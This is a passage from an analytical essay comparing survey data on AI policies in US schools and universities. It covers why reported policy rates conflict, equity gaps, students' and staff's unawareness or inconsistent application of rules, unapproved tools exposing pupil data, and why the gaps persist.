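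The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN) is an association for people who run school technology. In its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), 79% of 607 district technology leaders reported having AI guidelines. Yet *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) found that 58% of 1,254 principals surveyed over almost the same months had no written policy on generative AI.

| Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
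|---|---|---|---|
| District technology leaders | January–March 2026 | Any guidelines on generative AI | 79% |
| District technology leaders | January–March 2026 | A new policy specifically on AI | 38% |
| Principals | December 2025–February 2026 | A written policy on generative AI | At most 42% |
| Principals | 2025 | A school or district policy on AI use | 45% |
| Teachers | 2025 | A policy on academic integrity and AI | 34% |

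The figures conflict largely because CoSN's count of districts with "guidelines" included those that had updated an existing policy, such as the acceptable use policy that pupils agree to before they use school computers. A district that added a sentence about chatbots to that policy would count towards the 79%. Only 38% of districts had a new policy specifically on AI, which is close to what principals reported.

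Some of the gap between RAND's 45% and CoSN's 79% also comes from timing, because RAND's figure is from 2025 and CoSN's is from 2026. CoSN's 2025 figure was 57%, so comparing the same year reduces the difference from 34 points to 12.

The respondents also had different jobs, and a technology leader may have drafted guidelines that a principal did not know about. CoSN's respondents were nearly all from public school districts, whereas the principals' survey included private schools, which do less to organise their use of AI. People who belong to a technology association, or choose to answer its survey, may also work in districts that are more interested in AI.

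District size probably doesn't explain the difference. CoSN counts every district equally, while a survey of principals gives more weight to districts with more schools. Larger districts tend to do more about AI, so this weighting should raise the principals' figure.

Both results can therefore be right. About four in five districts had something in writing that touched on AI, but fewer than half of schools had an AI policy that the principal recognised as one. I expect a parent asking about the school's rule to care more about the second figure.

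Schools without a written policy may still have a position on student AI use. Of the principals, 48% encouraged students to use AI within rules, and another 46% discouraged it without banning it. Since at most 42% had a written policy, about half of all schools seem to have an unwritten position, which each teacher may remember differently. The College Board, which runs the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, also found that only a minority of American high schools had an official, uniform policy for students.

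A small district without a policy can start from a model such as Ohio's. Some state laws require districts to have a policy, but they can't ensure that people will read it.

### Less guidance in poorer schools

Schools with poorer pupils are less likely to offer guidance on AI. Kaufman and colleagues found that 13% of principals reported such guidance in 2023–24 at schools where at least three-quarters of pupils were eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. At schools where fewer than a quarter were eligible, 25% did.

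Teacher training followed a similar pattern. RAND projected from districts' plans that nearly all low-poverty districts would have trained teachers on AI by autumn 2025, compared with six in ten high-poverty districts, according to Education Week. Some districts may not have carried out their plans.

Campos and Singleton found a smaller but persistent gap between schools with more and less disadvantaged pupils. They scored each school on an index with seven parts, including its written policy, staff training and AI tutoring. A school whose pupils were one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored about 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower. A drop of 0.11 would move an average school from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Private schools scored about 0.4 standard deviations below ordinary public schools, so money alone can't explain which schools have guidance.

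A low score on the index isn't necessarily bad, because schools also earn points for encouraging student use and expecting to use more AI in future. A school that had carefully decided to keep chatbots out would therefore score lower.

A principal's belief that AI helped learning was the best predictor of a high score, but it didn't account for the gap between richer and poorer schools. District size accounted for roughly a third of that gap, while spending per pupil did not strongly predict a school's score. This suggests that poorer schools in small districts need help writing rules and training staff, perhaps from a state agency or a group of neighbouring districts. A campaign to make principals more enthusiastic might raise scores everywhere without narrowing the gap.

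### Rules that people don't know

The clearest evidence on students' awareness of university rules comes from a small German study, *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026). In late 2024, Neumann, Bischof and colleagues surveyed 151 students of business information systems and e-government at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Hannover, then compared what the students believed with the university's regulations.

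Of the 151 students, 129 (85.43%) used generative AI in their studies. The researchers asked whether that use complied with the rules:

| Answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Unsure | 43.7% |
| Thought it complied | 37.2% |
| Thought it might break the rules | 19.1% |

A university working group started on rules soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the guidelines for theses and written exams covered generative AI. But in most year groups, more than half the students didn't know the rules. The researchers had expected awareness to grow as students progressed, but found considerable uncertainty until the end of the degree. The evidence for the later stages is weak, since only six students in their sixth term took part.

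Students might have remained uncertain even after reading the rules. Neumann and colleagues found ambiguous terms in the regulations, and some instructors encouraged AI for coding or polishing text although the formal rules didn't mention it. The study covers about a quarter of the students in two computing-related programmes, all volunteers, so its 85% figure is a poor estimate for German students in general.

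The Digital Education Council's much larger *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), with more than 45,000 responses from 35 countries, points the same way. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) reports that almost 90% of students surveyed used AI in their learning, 77% of faculty used it in their teaching, and most students took assessments without knowing whether they could use AI. Those students may not have read the rules, or there may have been no written rules. At Middlebury, by contrast, only 19.0% of students found the policies unclear.

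Some American schoolteachers may also be unaware of their schools' AI policies. In spring 2025, 45% of principals in RAND's surveys reported an AI policy, but only 19% of teachers in Gallup's survey did. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the 26-point difference doesn't measure how many teachers were unaware of their school's policy. To measure that, researchers would have to question principals and teachers at the same schools and ask to see the written policy.

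The AI rule should appear where people already look, which for students is usually the assignment brief, because a better-written policy won't help those who never open it. An instructor could also include one question about the rule in the first online quiz of the term and see at once how many students get it wrong.

### Rules that people can't apply

Teachers can know what a policy says and still not know what to do. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI, which also found that half of American schools had no policy. If the 6% is a share of all teachers, including those without a policy, then perhaps only one in eight teachers with a policy found it clear.

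Students don't always define cheating the way written policies do. K-12 Dive reports that most students in RAND's December 2025 survey thought it was cheating to get homework answers directly from AI, but not to use it for brainstorming or looking up facts. Many instructors would agree, but a default ban like the one at Brandeis also forbids brainstorming.

Staff can find it just as hard to tell which uses of generative AI are appropriate. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026) reports a survey at one institution in which appropriate uses were not obvious to participants. Staff varied so much in their own use and expertise that many would have struggled to recognise an educationally appropriate use, or to tell whether their students were making one. Students were more positive about the benefits and mainly used generative AI to improve their language and produce text. Rules about "editing" and "writing"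 are also hardest to separate for these uses.

*'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November on another study that found major gaps in how students and lecturers see AI. Such gaps matter when a rule depends on judgment. If a policy permits "reasonable support", a student who sees the chatbot as a tutor and a lecturer who sees it as a ghostwriter can both think they are applying it correctly.

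The Higher Education Policy Institute's latest survey questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) describes AI as freeing time for deeper learning for some British students and risking becoming a crutch for others. A rule that students may use AI "to support learning" is meant to allow the first and prevent the second. But two students could type the same request for a summary, one to prepare for the reading and the other to avoid it.

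Examples are the best remedy for an unclear policy. A department could give ten lecturers and ten students the same six cases, such as an outline written by a chatbot or a paragraph corrected by one, and ask which ones the policy allows. If they disagree about a case, the policy needs a sentence on it. This would take an afternoon and tell the department more than asking everyone whether the policy is clear.

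### Rules that people ignore

Two articles on the British site Wonkhe disagree about how much of the problem is student confusion. Otley, the student union officer, argues that the real challenge for academic integrity is students' confidence about where they stand. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, argue that students are making rational choices in a system that has removed the incentives to learn, and aren't confused at all.

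RAND's figures give Dickinson and Marshall some support. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that 67% of students surveyed in December 2025 thought relying on AI for schoolwork was bad for critical thinking, up from 54% ten months earlier. Since 62% used AI for homework, at least 29% must have done so while believing that such use was harmful. Another lesson on the dangers of AI probably wouldn't change what these students do, because their homework is due long before they would notice any damage to their thinking.

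However, most of that use may have been within the rules. Direct evidence of deliberate rule-breaking is scarce, partly because students have good reason not to admit it. The 19.1% at Hannover said only that they might be breaking the rules, which sounds more like uncertainty than an admission. The missing declarations at King's Business School are also ambiguous.

School discipline records are not enough to tell whether schools follow their written policies. Nearly half of the principals in Campos and Singleton's survey reported no disciplinary action over AI, although almost all the written policies covered academic honesty. Perhaps few pupils at those schools misused AI, but many may have done so without anyone being able to prove it, or teachers may have dealt with it quietly by asking pupils to redo the work.

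In RAND's survey, 86% of college students believed that their teachers were checking for AI, so more checking may change little. Half of the students in RAND's earlier report worried about a false accusation, so checking also worries students who have done nothing wrong. According to MeriTalk SLG, RAND instead recommends that pupils meet new material at home, with or without AI, and then practise it in class without AI, with the teacher present.

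Moving work into class is a good way to address the gap between written policy and practice because it doesn't depend on students choosing the harder option alone at night. A school that can't do this could change what earns marks, for example by giving credit for explaining an answer aloud. If it can do neither, it may be better to drop the chatbot ban and give honest advice than to keep a rule that only conscientious students follow.

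### Staff who use unapproved tools

Staff break rules too, and their mistakes can expose other people's data. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many teachers enter pupils' information into tools their school hasn't approved. Britten saw this happen in districts, but her examples don't show how common it is.

Campos and Singleton's survey put use of ChatGPT at about 90% for both teachers and principals and use of Gemini at about half, while education products such as MagicSchool were in single digits. Principals reported the figure for teachers, so it may be closer to the share of schools where teachers use ChatGPT than to the share of teachers who use it. The figure also doesn't separate personal accounts from district-approved ones. Still, contracts seem unlikely to cover all this use.

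Some of the tasks that staff use AI for can also expose pupils' data, which is a further reason for concern. Principals estimated that 28% of teachers used AI for grading and assessment, which often means giving it a pupil's work. Principals commonly used it for data analysis and reporting. Suppose a principal uploads a spreadsheet of absences to a free ChatGPT account to make a chart for the school board. If the spreadsheet includes names, the vendor now has the attendance records of every pupil at the school, and the board can't tell from the chart how the principal made it.

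Any of the four gaps could explain this. Only 34% of the districts in CoSN's survey had AI guidelines that covered data privacy, so the principal may have had no specific rule to follow, though FERPA would still apply. A principal in another district might not know about the approved list, or might think that removing surnames was enough. A third might know that the account was not allowed but use it anyway because a board meeting was an hour away.

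The principal in a hurry needs an approved tool that is as quick and as good as the forbidden one. Quality matters because people who dislike the approved product, like the university staff who complained that they could use only Copilot, have a reason to use something else. A district should also let staff report a mistake without automatic punishment. Otherwise it may not learn about the spreadsheet until something worse happens.

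### Why the gaps persist

Products change faster than committees can meet. Campos and Singleton asked principals whether any teachers at their school had been using generative AI in June of each year. The share who said yes rose from about 20% for June 2023 to 90% for June 2025. About 6% said yes for June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so some principals may have misremembered. The Hannover department, by comparison, had last made a major change to its two curricula in 2018.

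A quarter of the technology leaders in CoSN's survey had never heard the term "agentic AI", and only 36% could explain it. Robert Morris University already has a rule against students completing coursework with such software. Many districts would find it hard to write one, and pupils could be using these tools before staff know what they are called. Rules about tasks stay useful for longer, because "do the calculations yourself" still makes sense whatever the software can do.

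Leaving the rules to instructors also creates gaps, because students have to learn several sets of rules, and a course may have none if its lecturer is too busy to write them. In RAND's latest survey, a majority of college students said the rules varied. Schools have a similar problem when a district leaves decisions to teachers without helping them decide.

Training might help, but there has been little of it. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, in which 85% of teachers had used AI in 2024–25 but only about half had received any training or information from their school. More than 80% of students told RAND that their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

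This was partly a choice. In interviews for an earlier RAND study, district leaders said they had focused on getting teachers to use AI and paid less attention to rules for students, mainly because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier (Diliberti, Schwartz et al., 2024, *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms*). That priority was understandable, but it left many teachers using chatbots themselves before they had any definite guidance to give their students.

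Training has since become more common. In early 2026, 70% of districts in CoSN's survey had an initiative to train teaching staff on generative AI, up from 51% a year before. But that figure would include a district that offered only an hour on writing better prompts, which wouldn't help a teacher decide whether a pupil's outline broke the rules.

Some rules would fail even with perfect training, because nobody can see whether people follow them. Schools can't watch what a pupil does at home or what a principal does on a personal laptop. New York City's moratorium has the same weakness on a larger scale. Before adopting a rule, a committee could ask what a breach would look like and who would notice it. If nobody would, the committee can still offer the rule as advice, but it shouldn't attach a penalty.
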